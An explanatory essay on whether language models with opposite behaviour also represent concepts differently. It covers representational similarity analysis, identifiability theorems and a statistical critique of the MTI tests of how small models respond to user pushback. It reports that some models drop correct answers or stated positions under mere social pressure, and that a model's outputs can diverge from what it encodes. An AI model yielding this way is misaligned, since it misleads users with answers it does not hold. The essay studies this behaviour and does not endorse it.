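# Do language models that behave in opposite ways also represent concepts differently?

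## The question and the concepts it needs

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text, or token. It turns each token of its input into a long list of numbers, passes those numbers through a stack of layers, and converts the result into a probability for every possible next token. Users see only the output, but researchers who have the model's weights can also record the numbers the layers produce, called activations. They can then compare two models by *behaviour*, meaning what the models output, or by *internal representation*, meaning the pattern of activations that encodes a concept or an input.

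Models of similar ability respond quite differently when a user disagrees with them. *MTI* (Jeong, 2026) tested ten small models with a fixed series of objections: polite disagreement, a confident counter-assertion, an appeal to authority, emotional pressure and finally a challenge to the model's competence. One model never changed its stated position, and another changed it every time. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which yields, with Llama 3.2 3B, which holds firm. The two arranged 21 emotion concepts in much the same way, although one might expect a model that gives in easily to encode something differently, perhaps the gap between a calm exchange and a hostile one. Must models that behave in opposite ways also differ in how they encode concepts? And can what a single model says differ from what it encodes?

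A *behavioural dimension* is a measurable tendency in a model's outputs, such as how often it drops an answer under pressure. A *facet* is a part of a dimension that researchers score separately. For example, Jeong's Compliance dimension has one facet for changing a stated view under pressure and another for obeying formatting instructions, and a model can score high on one and low on the other. Two models show *opposed behaviour* when they score near opposite ends of the same measure.

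### Inside the model

Current language models are mostly transformers, and the standard picture of their internals comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token starts as a vector. Every layer computes a result from that vector and adds it back in, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. This running sum is called the *residual stream*. At each token position, it has 1,536 numbers in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 3,072 in Llama 3.2 3B. Both models have 28 layers. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector into scores for the next token.

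The *readout* is the later computation that turns a representation into an output. It includes the unembedding and every layer after the point where the representation is taken. For a vector taken after the last layer, the readout is little more than the unembedding.

Many concepts seem to correspond roughly to directions in this space, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. A *concept vector* is one such direction, and researchers usually find it by averaging. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories in which a character feels a given emotion. They covered 171 emotions, with twelve stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion. They recorded the residual stream as the model processed the stories, averaged it over all the stories for one emotion, and subtracted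 the average across emotions. The subtraction removes what all the stories have in common and leaves what is specific to one emotion, such as guilt. Jeong used a simpler procedure, with short ready-made passages, only the last token of each passage, and the mean of the 21 emotions as the baseline. A concept vector therefore depends on the procedure as well as the model, so two studies' "anger vectors" may differ.

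*The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, distinguishes two uses for a direction. *Probing* measures the concept by projecting activations onto the direction. *Steering* moves the activations along it.

A *probe* is any simple classifier trained to read a property from activations. When Sofroniew and colleagues changed only the number of milligrams in a message about taking Tylenol for back pain, from safe doses to dangerous ones, the readings of their emotion probes shifted with the dose. That is good evidence that the probes pick up meaning as well as vocabulary, but it doesn't settle whether the model uses the information. A probe that fails is even harder to interpret. In *Before the Choice* (2026), a probe scored 0.020 on a task where a baseline with no access to activations scored 0.195 using only seven features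 of the text and the model's visible choice. A follow-up found that the probe's design had made it insensitive to the identity of the labels it was supposed to recover, so its failure could not prove that the model lacked the representation.

Steering gets closer to testing cause and effect. Researchers add a vector to the residual stream while the model is running and observe how the output changes. The effects can be erratic. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes vectors that work on average but have no effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others. Braun argues that this happens because a single straight direction is often a poor approximation of how the model represents a behaviour. Steering can still be useful when the approximation is imperfect. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) argues that steering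 needs only places in the network where adding a vector has a predictable effect.

A *base model* has been through pretraining only, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of mostly human writing. An *instruct model* is a base model trained further to follow instructions and answer as an assistant. The Qwen and Llama models in Jeong's pair are both instruct models. Because a base model and its instruct version share a starting point, comparing them isolates the effects of the later training far better than comparing two unrelated models does.

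### Three meanings of "represents it differently"

The claim that two models represent anger differently could be about the *arrangement* of their concepts. For example, anger might be close to fear and far from calm in one model but have different neighbours in the other. A model's *concept geometry* is the pattern of similarities among a set of its concept vectors. It is a property of the model as a whole and does not depend on the current conversation.

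The claim could instead be about the *internal state on a given input*. If a user writes, "You're wrong, and I'm tired of explaining this," one model's activations may lie far along the anger direction and the other's hardly along it at all, even though anger has the same neighbouring concepts in both models. Mapping the concepts would not reveal this difference, so researchers have to run both models on that message and compare their activations.

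Alternatively, the two models may reach the same internal state but differ in the *readout*, which is how later layers use that state. For example, both may encode that the user is angry, equally strongly and at the same depth, but later layers lead one model to apologize and retract its answer and the other to restate its answer politely.

Evidence for one of these is often no evidence for the others, and much of the disagreement about opposed models comes from confusing them. In one sense, the answer is trivially yes. If two models give different outputs to the same input, something between input and output has to differ. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) notes that the representations must be dissimilar at some layer, unless the final layer alone accounts for the difference in outputs. The models' states are therefore almost guaranteed to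 differ right before the output. It is an open question how far back that difference goes, and whether it reaches the middle layers or affects the arrangement of concepts at all. Similar outputs are even weaker evidence of similar representations, since models with quite dissimilar representations can produce them.

### Comparing arrangements: a worked example

Two models' anger vectors cannot be compared entry by entry. If the models have different widths, the entries don't match up, as with a list of 1,536 numbers and a list of 3,072. Even if the widths were the same, the comparison would fail because the axes of the residual stream have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour but different coordinates.

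Comparing distances avoids this problem. For example, a toy model with a two-dimensional residual stream might represent joy at (1, 0), calm at (0.8, 0.6) and anger at (−0.6, 0.8). We leave out the subtraction of the mean to keep the numbers simple. Each vector has length 1, so the cosine of the angle between two of them is their dot product. The *cosine distance* is 1 minus that cosine.

- Joy and calm: 1 − (1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6) = 0.2
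- Joy and anger: 1 − (1 × −0.6 + 0 × 0.8) = 1.6
- Calm and anger: 1 − (0.8 × −0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 1.0

A distance of 0 means the same direction, 1 a right angle and 2 opposite directions. Set out as a table, these numbers form a *representational dissimilarity matrix*, or RDM:

| | joy | calm | anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **joy** | 0 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| **calm** | 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| **anger** | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0 |

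The format comes from neuroscience. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* defines the basic version as a square, symmetric table with zeros on the diagonal, where each other entry measures how much the brain's responses to two stimuli differ.

Rotating all three vectors a quarter-turn anticlockwise sends (x, y) to (−y, x). Joy moves to (0, 1), calm to (−0.6, 0.8) and anger to (−0.8, −0.6). Calm is now where anger used to be, so matching the two versions by coordinates would wrongly pair calm with anger. But the dot product of joy and calm is still 0.8, so their distance is still 0.2, and the other two distances are still 1.6 and 1.0. The same holds for any rotation *Q* in any number of dimensions, because (*Qu*)·(*Qv*) = *u*·*v*. The width of the vectors doesn't matter either, since adding a thousand zeros to the end of each one leaves the table unchanged.

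*Representational geometry* recommends RDMs to neuroscientists because they remove the need to work out which neuron in one brain corresponds to which in another. *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* draws a comparison with the street layouts of Madison, Wisconsin, and São Paulo, which can be similar even though São Paulo is vastly larger.

To compare two models, researchers correlate the entries on one side of the diagonal in their RDMs. The *RDM correlation* in this literature is usually Spearman's ρ, which replaces each distance with its rank. In the toy model, joy–calm ranks first, calm–anger second and joy–anger third. A second model with distances of 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3 for the same pairs has the same ranking, so ρ = 1, although its emotions are noticeably more evenly spread. If a third model has the first two ranks swapped, so that calm and anger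 are closest together, ρ falls to 0.5. Reversing the whole ranking gives ρ = −1. Three pairs are far too few for a serious comparison, but a set of 21 emotions gives 210 pairs.

Treating models that differ only by a rotation as equivalent is a choice. Some researchers have wanted to ignore any invertible linear transformation, including stretching and shearing, because the next layer could undo it. The main objection, reported by Klabunde and colleagues, is that this standard makes practically all representations equivalent when they have more dimensions than there are items to compare. With 21 emotions in 1,536 dimensions, almost any two models would match perfectly, whereas they can fail the stricter test that allows only rotations.

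Two models can have a perfect RDM correlation and still differ under the other two meanings, as the toy model shows. Suppose two models have identical concept vectors, so ρ = 1, and each drops its answer whenever the dot product of its current state with a readout vector is positive. If both are in the calm state, (0.8, 0.6), but the readout vector is (1, −1) in one and (−1, 1) in the other, the first scores 0.2 and drops its answer, while the second scores −0.2 and keeps it. The models can also behave in opposite ways with the same readout vector, (1, −1), if the same message puts one in the joy state and the other in the anger state. Their scores are then 1 and −1.4, so the first drops its answer and the second keeps it.

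### Between two models, and within one

The comparisons so far, all between different models, bear directly on whether opposite behaviour requires opposite representations. But two models from different companies differ in training data, size, tokenizer and much else, and any of these could produce a difference in either measure.

Other studies compare a model's outputs with its own activations. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, found that the model's activations lay mostly near a conflict-avoidant mode (84.7%), while its outputs more often resembled a different mode, closer to plain social agreeableness (54.2%). *From Associations to Activations* (2026), however, compared the word similarities expressed in eight models' text outputs with those in their hidden states, and recovered a good part of the internal geometry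 from the outputs alone.

If a model gives in to a user while still encoding its original answer as correct, its output differs from its internal state. That doesn't show whether a firmer model encodes anything differently.

### Single and double dissociation

Researchers call it a *dissociation* when two measures, here behaviour and representation, differ or change independently. The term comes from neuropsychology, where a *single dissociation* means that damage to one brain region disrupts one ability and spares another. Damasceno (2010), in *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders*, explains that this is weak evidence for separate mechanisms because one task may simply be more demanding, so that any damage would affect it first. A *double dissociation*, which Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced in 1955, adds a second patient with the reverse pattern. In the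 classic example, Broca's patients lost fluent speech but could understand language, while Wernicke's patients spoke fluently but incoherently and understood little.

By this standard, opposite behaviour with matching concept geometry is a single dissociation, and a version of Damasceno's worry applies. The behavioural test may detect differences that the RDM is too coarse to show, or emotions may be the wrong concepts to look at. The reverse case would be two models that behave alike but arrange the same concepts differently.

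Psychologists also look for dissociations between two measures of the same person, in people without brain damage. In the strongest form, a change in conditions raises one measure and lowers the other. Schmidt and Biafora (2023) prove in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* that the two measures then cannot be both increasing or both decreasing functions of one underlying source. In a language model, such a dissociation between a behavioural score and a probe reading would rule out the idea that both measure the same internal quantity.

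A double dissociation would not establish that the model has one module for encoding and another for behaving. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites a long line of work in which double dissociations appeared in distributed networks, including artificial neural networks, that had no separable components. Language models are also distributed networks, so even a clean double dissociation would not show where in the model the difference lies.

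## What mathematics says about outputs and representations

If two models give different outputs to the same message, then at any given depth, their internal states differ, their later layers compute different functions, or both. If the states and the functions were both the same, the outputs would be too. The rule of Klabunde and colleagues is the case just before the final layer.

How much this rules out depends on which layers the models share. If a company fine-tunes only the first ten layers of a model, the later layers stay the same, so any change in behaviour must come from a change in the state at layer ten. Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B share no layers, so both possibilities remain open at every depth. Jeong took Llama's emotion vectors from about 39% of the way through the model, and the argument does not require a difference there.

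### Opposite answers from the same geometry

The toy model with three emotions shows that an RDM only loosely constrains a model's answers. Joy is at (1, 0), calm at (0.8, 0.6) and anger at (−0.6, 0.8). Suppose the model answers "yes" when the dot product of its state with a readout vector is positive, and "no" when negative. With the readout (1, 0), the dot product is the first coordinate, so joy (1) and calm (0.8) give "yes" and anger (−0.6) gives "no".

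| Change to the model | joy | calm | anger | RDM correlation with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | yes | no | 1 |
| Readout reversed to (−1, 0) | no | no | yes | 1 |
| All three concept vectors reversed | no | no | yes | 1 |
| Calm moved to (0.8, −0.6) | yes | yes | no | 0.5 |

Reversing the readout flips every answer but doesn't change the concept vectors, so the RDM stays the same. Reversing the vectors also flips every answer without changing the RDM, because (−*u*)·(−*v*) = *u*·*v*. Moving calm changes no answers, because its first coordinate is still 0.8, but it does change the RDM. Calm's distance from anger rises from 1.0 to 1.96, so calm and anger replace joy and anger as the most distant pair, and the correlation drops to 0.5.

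The two reversals are the same change in different coordinates. Rotating the whole plane by 180 degrees, including the readout, converts one into the other without changing any answer. So for two models from different companies, it is meaningless to ask whether the vectors or the readout point the "wrong" way. The models differ in how the vectors lie relative to the readout, but an RDM contains only how the vectors lie relative to each other. Klabunde and colleagues use a sign reversal as an intuitive example of a difference that researchers may want to ignore when deciding whether two representations are equivalent. They also warn against comparing outputs with measures that allow such equivalences, because any measure that ignores the order of the coordinates would treat two classifiers as equivalent when each is 100% certain of a different class.

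Subtracting the mean can also hide a constant difference between models. Suppose a second model has the same three vectors with (−2, 0) added to each. The scores become −1, −1.2 and −2.6, so this model always answers "no". But subtracting the mean removes the added vector, leaving centred vectors identical to the first model's. Jeong's subtraction would likewise remove a tendency to stand firm that is the same for every emotion.

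Jeong concludes from the matching geometry that the behavioural difference arises downstream, in layers that use a shared emotion representation. The toy cases show that this is possible but not necessary. The difference could also come from a constant shift, or from a different internal state in response to the same hostile message, and either would occur at the same depth as the emotion vectors or earlier.

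### What identical outputs imply

Some results show how outputs constrain representations. In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved that if two models always assign the same probabilities, their last-layer representations are the same up to an invertible linear map, which may stretch and shear the space as well as rotate it.

The theorem covers models whose probabilities have the form

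*p*(*y* | *x*) = exp(*f*(*x*)·*g*(*y*)) / Σ exp(*f*(*x*)·*g*(*y*′)),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens *y*′. In a language model, *f*(*x*) is the vector after the last layer for input *x*, and *g*(*y*) is the unembedding vector for token *y*. Both have *M* entries.

The proof is short. Divide the probability of one token, *a*, by that of another, *b*. The sum cancels, and the logarithm of the ratio is (*g*(*a*) − *g*(*b*))·*f*(*x*). If a second model, with *f*′ and *g*′, assigns the same probabilities, then

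(*g*(*a*) − *g*(*b*))·*f*(*x*) = (*g*′(*a*) − *g*′(*b*))·*f*′(*x*).

Choosing *M* pairs of tokens gives *M* such equations, which can be written together as *L*ᵀ*f*(*x*) = *L*′ᵀ*f*′(*x*). Each column of *L* and *L*′ is the difference between the unembedding vectors of one pair. If both matrices are invertible, then *f*(*x*) = *A* *f*′(*x*), where the matrix *A* is the same for every input.

The requirement that these matrices be invertible is called the diversity condition. It means the differences between unembedding vectors must span the whole space, which takes at least *M* + 1 tokens. Language models meet this minimum easily; GPT-2, for instance, has about 50,000 tokens, far more than the number of entries in its vectors.

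Even so, models with identical outputs can have different RDMs, because stretching the concept vectors changes the angles between them. Suppose we triple the second coordinate of every concept vector in the toy model and divide the second coordinate of every readout vector by three. Every dot product between a concept and a readout stays the same, so every output does too. But the distance between calm and anger falls from 1.0 to 0.21, while the distance between joy and calm rises from 0.2 to 0.59, which makes calm and anger the closest pair. The RDM correlation between the original and stretched models is 0.5, so they look rather different by Jeong's measure even though they behave identically.

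For opposed models, the converse of the theorem matters more. If *A* relates the two sets of states and its inverse transpose relates the two sets of unembedding differences, every dot product is the same and so are the outputs. Models with different outputs must therefore break this joint condition, but their states and their unembedding differences can still each match linearly. In the reversed-readout model, the states are identical and the readout vectors differ only by a factor of −1, so each set is linearly related to its counterpart, but the two relations are not paired as the condition requires.

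The theorem also applies only to models with the same vocabulary and width, and Qwen and Llama differ in width. *All or None* (2024) relaxes the width and diversity requirements but proves only a looser kind of equivalence. More importantly, the theorem covers only the last layer, so it guarantees nothing about a layer 39% of the way through a model. When Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, the last layers were much closer to being linear transformations of each other than three earlier layers were. This fits the theorem but isn't a strict test of it, because the models differ in size and don't have identical outputs.

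### When outputs are only nearly identical

Separately trained models almost never have exactly the same output probabilities. The usual measure of this difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each label or token, it takes the logarithm of the ratio of the first model's probability to the second's, then averages these logarithms, weighted by the first model's probabilities. Labels or tokens that the first model gives almost no probability therefore have little effect on the result.

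Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that a small KL divergence between two models' output distributions does not guarantee similar representations. However small the divergence required, there are two models at least that close whose last-layer representations no linear map can match. Their construction is easiest to picture on a circle, where each label has a readout vector pointing to a different place and the label's inputs cluster around that vector. In the second model, the labels are in a different order around the circle, and each cluster has moved with its label. Every input is still closest to the right readout vector, but the labels have different neighbours.

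Now suppose we lengthen all the readout vectors in both models. The probabilities of all but the most likely label shrink towards zero, and the KL divergence shrinks with them. The clusters don't move, so the representations are as different as before. In a simulation, increasing the length from 3 to 18 cut the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map relates two representations perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relation, never rose above 0.001.

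Something similar can happen in ordinary training. Nielsen and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice with two-dimensional representations. In one run, the truck images lay between automobiles and ships, and in the other, between automobiles and horses. The test losses were almost equal (1.19 and 1.18), but the mean canonical correlation between the representations was only 0.55. This shows that equally good models can have different representations. However, the KL divergence between their outputs was about 1.1, so the outputs were not nearly identical.

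The same paper defines the log-likelihood variance distance and shows that models close by this measure do have similar representations. The distance compares the models' log probabilities, rescaled by how much they vary, and measures how far the difference between the models is from being constant across inputs and across labels. Because it uses logarithms, a thousandfold change in a tiny probability counts as much as a thousandfold change in a large one. In the simulation, this distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence fell sharply. If the distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the representations, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match, is at most 2*M*ε, where M is the width of the representations. The bound is informative only when it is below 1, which for a width of 1,536 requires ε to be under about 0.0003. The image classifiers' distributions were already too far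 apart for the bound to be informative. But in small synthetic tasks, wider networks had both smaller distances and more similar representations, so the relationship seems to extend beyond what the bound covers.

A follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), uses a simpler distance, the root-mean-square difference between the two models' logits (the raw scores that a model converts to probabilities). A small logit distance guarantees that the last layers are close to linearly related. A small KL divergence guarantees this only if every token always has at least some minimum probability τ, and then only weakly, because the squared logit distance can be as much as 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so that factor is at least 23 million.

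The follow-up also tested the difference in *distillation*, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. The teacher classified bird images by species and also encoded attributes such as crest colour. Students trained to minimize KL divergence identified the species correctly 93% of the time, slightly more often than the teacher. But a linear probe recovered the attributes from their representations only 6% of the time, compared with 92% for the teacher and about 3% by chance. When students were trained on a version of the logit distance instead, the probe recovered the attributes 75% of the time.

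Here the models behave alike but encode concepts differently, the reverse of the Qwen and Llama case. The result comes from small image classifiers, and the teacher was explicitly taught the attributes, so it doesn't show how often language models diverge this way. It does show that a student trained only on a teacher's outputs can reproduce the teacher's answers without encoding its concepts.

### Networks simple enough to solve exactly

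Jeong's vectors come from the middle of a model, where these theorems don't apply. For hidden layers, the most complete results concern two-layer linear networks, which *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyses exactly. These networks multiply the input *x* by a matrix *W*₁ to get the hidden representation *h* = *W*₁*x*, then multiply *h* by a readout matrix *W*₂ to get the output *W*₂*W*₁*x*.

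For any invertible matrix *Q*, replacing *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹ leaves the product of the two matrices unchanged. The network therefore gives the same output for every input, but its hidden representation changes from *h* to *Qh*. The hidden layer can also carry information irrelevant to the task, provided the readout cancels it. Together, these freedoms allow almost any arrangement of the hidden representations. Braun and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that assigns items to places in a hierarchy. They chose weights that still solved the task but made the items' hidden representations, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant.

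Changing *W*₂ but not *W*₁ can also change the network's output without affecting the hidden layer, as in the reversed-readout example. When Braun and colleagues let networks move randomly among solutions with this much freedom, the correlations between their similarity matrices fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function.

Braun and colleagues tested several possible explanations for why trained networks so often resemble each other. Robustness to noise in the weights restricts the hidden representation, but good performance on new data doesn't, and neither does robustness to noise in the input, which depends only on the product *W*₂*W*₁. Errors in the readout weights matter more when the hidden activations are large, and errors in the first layer matter more when the readout weights are large. With the noise scaled suitably, the expected extra error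 grows with the sum of the squared activations and squared readout weights.

In a network with a single hidden unit, an activation of 1 and a readout weight of 1 give an output of 1, and the sum of their squares is 2. An activation of 10 and a weight of 0.1 give the same output, but the sum is 100.01. In a larger network, minimizing this sum fixes the hidden representation up to rotations and reflections, and therefore the RDM. Networks that solve the same task in the most robust way must therefore have the same geometry.

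Robustness to weight noise can explain why networks that do the same thing have similar representations, but it gives no reason to expect different representations in networks that do opposite things. Suppose a second network learns the same task as the first, with the sign of every target reversed. In the formulas of Braun and colleagues, the most robust solution changes the sign of *W*₂ and leaves *W*₁ as it was. The two networks then give exactly opposite outputs, are equally robust, and have identical RDMs.

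Linear networks are far simpler than transformers, so Braun and colleagues repeated the exercise with a nonlinear network that recognizes handwritten digits. They adjusted its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while the predicted digit stayed the same for every training image. Other edits changed the network's similarity matrix while preserving its outputs exactly. These demonstrations show that representations can differ while predictions stay the same, but not how often training produces such differences. Training doesn't select solutions at random and may well favour compact, robust ones.

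### Why representational similarity can still guarantee functional similarity

Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that if two representations are fully similar, they are also functionally similar for every task that depends only on the input. This is compatible with the preceding result, although it sounds like the opposite, because "functional" and "similar" have different meanings in the two results.

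Braun and colleagues define a network's function as its actual output. Almudévar and Ortega call two representations functionally similar for a task when both contain the same information about the correct answer, so that knowing one adds nothing to what the other reveals about it. They call them representationally similar when both contain the same information about the whole input. In that case, both must also contain the same information about any feature of the input, such as whether the user is angry. But functional similarity doesn't guarantee representational similarity, because two models can both keep the information a task needs and discard different details.

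Almudévar and Ortega's definition of functional similarity concerns what an ideal readout could extract, and they state that it doesn't require the models' own readouts to agree. In the toy model, reversing the readout doesn't change the information about anger. A researcher could fit a new readout to either version and get the same answers, so the two versions count as functionally similar even though their own readouts never give the same answer. By the same standard, a model that backs down when a user is angry and one that holds firm could be functionally similar with respect to anger.

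In practice, no readout can extract everything, so Almudévar and Ortega also define both kinds of similarity relative to a limited family of readouts, such as linear ones. They tested the theory on 58 image models, none of them transformers, using *stitching*. This involves training a small map from one model's hidden layer to another's, then checking how well the second model's later layers perform with the translated input. Across 12,459 comparisons between layers, nearly perfect representational similarity almost always came with stitched accuracy above 95% of the original. High stitched accuracy was also common when representational similarity was low, as the theory predicts. Because the map is trained, it can undo a rotation or a reversal, so high stitched accuracy shows only that the second model could use the first one's representation after translation.

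In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) prove a precise link to readouts for two other common similarity measures, centred kernel alignment and a version of canonical correlation analysis. Suppose we fit the best linear readout to each model for a task, measure how well the two readouts' outputs agree, and average that agreement over a wide range of tasks. The similarity score equals this average, suitably normalized. The result doesn't directly cover rank correlations between RDMs, but Almudévar and Ortega found that these scores closely tracked their own measure of how well one representation can be reconstructed from the other (*R*² = 0.91).

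An average over many tasks can be high even when two models differ on the one that matters. Suppose two 20-dimensional representations match perfectly along 19 directions and are unrelated along the last. The canonical correlation score, which averages the squared correlations, is 19/20, or 0.95. If the decision to back down depends on the last direction, the models can still behave in opposite ways. Harvey and colleagues therefore also derive the agreement for the best and worst possible tasks, and they suggest comparing models on a single task chosen in advance. For models that behave in opposite ways, that task could be to predict from the internal state whether the user has given a good reason to change the answer.

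## Establishing that two models behave oppositely, on one facet or several

Before comparing the internals of two opposed models, researchers have to show that the models behave oppositely. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B, that evidence comes from the Model Temperament Index (MTI), a set of behavioural tests. *Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) presented the index as a way to profile models rather than diagnose faults, so neither end of a scale counts as better. It was then a design that nobody had validated at scale. A month later, in *MTI*, Jeong used it to measure ten small models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters.

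The index has four axes. Reactivity is how much a model's output changes when the task stays the same but the wording or setting changes, for example from a hospital to a boardroom. Compliance is how far a model follows an instruction, or gives in to a user, when doing so conflicts with what it would otherwise do. Sociality is how much attention a model gives to the relationship with the user when nothing in the prompt asks for it. Resilience is how well a model's answers hold up under overload, contradictory information and false premises.

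Jeong ran every model at temperature 0, which makes the output repeatable, and with its default system prompt. Scripts did nearly all the scoring by counting keywords, measuring lengths and checking rules, although for two measures the models rated their own responses. No humans rated the responses. Anyone with the same models and scripts can therefore reproduce the scores exactly, including any systematic scoring errors.

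Each test has two stages, to separate ability from disposition. The first checks whether the model can do something, such as write exactly three sentences. The second checks whether it still does so when this conflicts with its usual behaviour, and only this stage counts towards the score. Without the first stage, a model that can't count sentences would look like one that ignores instructions. But the first stage is pass or fail, so a model that can barely meet a constraint passes along with one that meets it easily, and any later failures count as disposition.

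### Giving in and following the format

One facet of Compliance measures how a model responds to the series of five objections. In one scenario, the user asks whether remote work is more productive than office work, and the appeal to authority cites Harvard Business Review and McKinsey. After each objection, a script searches for phrases such as "I believe" to extract the model's current position and records a flip if the position has reversed. The *flip rate* is the share of ten scenarios with at least one flip.

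Jeong also reports the average turn at which a model first flips, and calls it "Number of Flip". The name comes from Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, who use it for the number of times a model changes sides during a conversation. They call the turn of the first flip "Turn of Flip".

The script may count too much as a flip. In one of Jeong's examples, a model first calls remote work more productive and later says that office work has advantages, but a person could say both without changing their mind. Not every flip is a fault, either, since a user who cites research has given a reason, though a thin one. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, criticize earlier tests for failing to separate giving in from justified updating, and they score the two separately. Under default conditions, the eight models they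 tested gave in to mere pressure in 33% of the relevant conversations on average. All eight updated whenever the user produced good evidence.

The other facet is how closely a model follows format constraints, such as answering in exactly three sentences, avoiding the word "the" or replying only in Korean. The score is the proportion of the constraint that the response satisfies, averaged over the scenarios where the model passed the ability check.

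These are the results for the ten models. The last column, from the Resilience axis, measures how well the answers hold up when a task contains a false premise, such as that Seoul is no longer the capital of South Korea.

| Model | Format score | Flip rate | Average turn of first flip | False-premise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.947 | 0.00 | never | 0.806 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.931 | 0.50 | 4.0 | 0.967 |
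| Gemma 2 9B | 0.901 | 1.00 | 2.4 | 0.933 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.893 | 0.70 | 2.6 | 0.854 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | 0.870 | 0.00 | never | 0.900 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.840 | 0.50 | 3.8 | 0.933 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 0.829 | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.967 |
| Phi-4-mini 3.8B | 0.738 | 0.00 | never | 0.933 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.681 | 0.70 | 3.3 | 0.827 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 0.500 | 0.00 | never | 1.000 |

The correlation between format score and flip rate is 0.002 across nine models, excluding the base model, which is an outlier on several measures. Jeong concludes that the two facets are fully independent, but nine models are too few to show that. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.66 to 0.66, so the facets could still be fairly strongly related in either direction.

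Jeong also cautions that the nine format scores all lie between 0.681 and 0.947, and a narrow range on one variable pushes a correlation towards zero. Jeong still favours independence, because the scores do vary somewhat (standard deviation about 0.09) and because Qwen 3 has the highest format score but never flips. Qwen 3 is a good counterexample to the idea that a model that obeys formatting instructions will also give in to users, but it doesn't show that the facets are unrelated in general.

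### How opposed are Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2?

In the paper on emotion geometry, Jeong reports a flip rate of 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 0.20 for Llama 3.2 3B, so Qwen gives in more often. But Qwen follows formatting instructions less well, with a format score of 0.61 compared with Llama's 0.85.

Those flip rates mean that one model flipped in eight of ten scenarios and the other in two of ten. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the models were equally likely to flip. Ten flips can be distributed among twenty scenarios in 184,756 ways. Qwen has eight of the flips in 2,025 of these, nine in 100, and all ten in one. Doubling the sum of these three counts, to include equally uneven splits in the other direction, gives 4,252 ways, or a *p*-value of about 0.023.

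The difference is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the flip rate runs from 0.44 to 0.97 for Qwen and from 0.03 to 0.56 for Llama. Fisher's test also treats the two sets of scenarios as unrelated. If both models were tested on the same ten scenarios, a paired test is more appropriate. Its *p*-value ranges from 0.031, if Llama flipped only in scenarios where Qwen also flipped, to 0.11, if Llama flipped only where Qwen did not.

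A bigger problem is that Jeong chose this pair because it was the strongest contrast in the dataset. The main comparison covers five instruct models. If all five really flipped half the time, the highest and lowest would still differ by an average of 3.6 flips in ten scenarios each, and by six or more about 9% of the time. For a pair chosen this way, a *p*-value of 0.09 is fairer than 0.023. A repeat with new scenarios would probably find a smaller gap.

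The labels are just as fragile. *MTI* calls a model "Guided" if its flip rate is above 0.60, "Independent" if it is below 0.30, and "mixed" in between. One more flip would have changed Llama from Independent to mixed, and two fewer would have changed Qwen from Guided to mixed. Jeong set these cut-offs using the same ten models that they classify, and calls them provisional.

The evidence for a difference in format is weaker still. Qwen passed the ability check in six of the ten scenarios and Llama in eight, so the two averages may have as few as four scenarios in common. Some of the gap could therefore come from differences in the constraints rather than between the models. Rounded to whole scenarios, the scores are about four successes in six against seven in eight, which gives a *p*-value of 0.54. This *p*-value is only a rough guide because responses can earn partial credit.

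Both models also satisfy more than half of what the format constraints require. Llama's score of 0.85 is almost exactly the average for the nine instruct models in *MTI*, while Qwen's 0.61 is below all of them. Jeong acknowledges that the gap is much larger for flips than for format but still places the models at opposite poles of both facets, although the data support opposition only on flips.

### Pressure on opinions and pressure on facts

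Neither Qwen 2.5 1.5B nor Llama 3.2 3B is among the ten models in *MTI*. The emotion-geometry paper cites *MTI* for its testing method, but the two papers describe different tests. In *MTI*, users challenge the model's opinion on a debatable topic. In the emotion-geometry paper, the model answers a factual question correctly, and the user then insists on a wrong answer for five turns. The factual test is better in that every flip is an error, but its flip rates aren't interchangeable with those from the opinion test.

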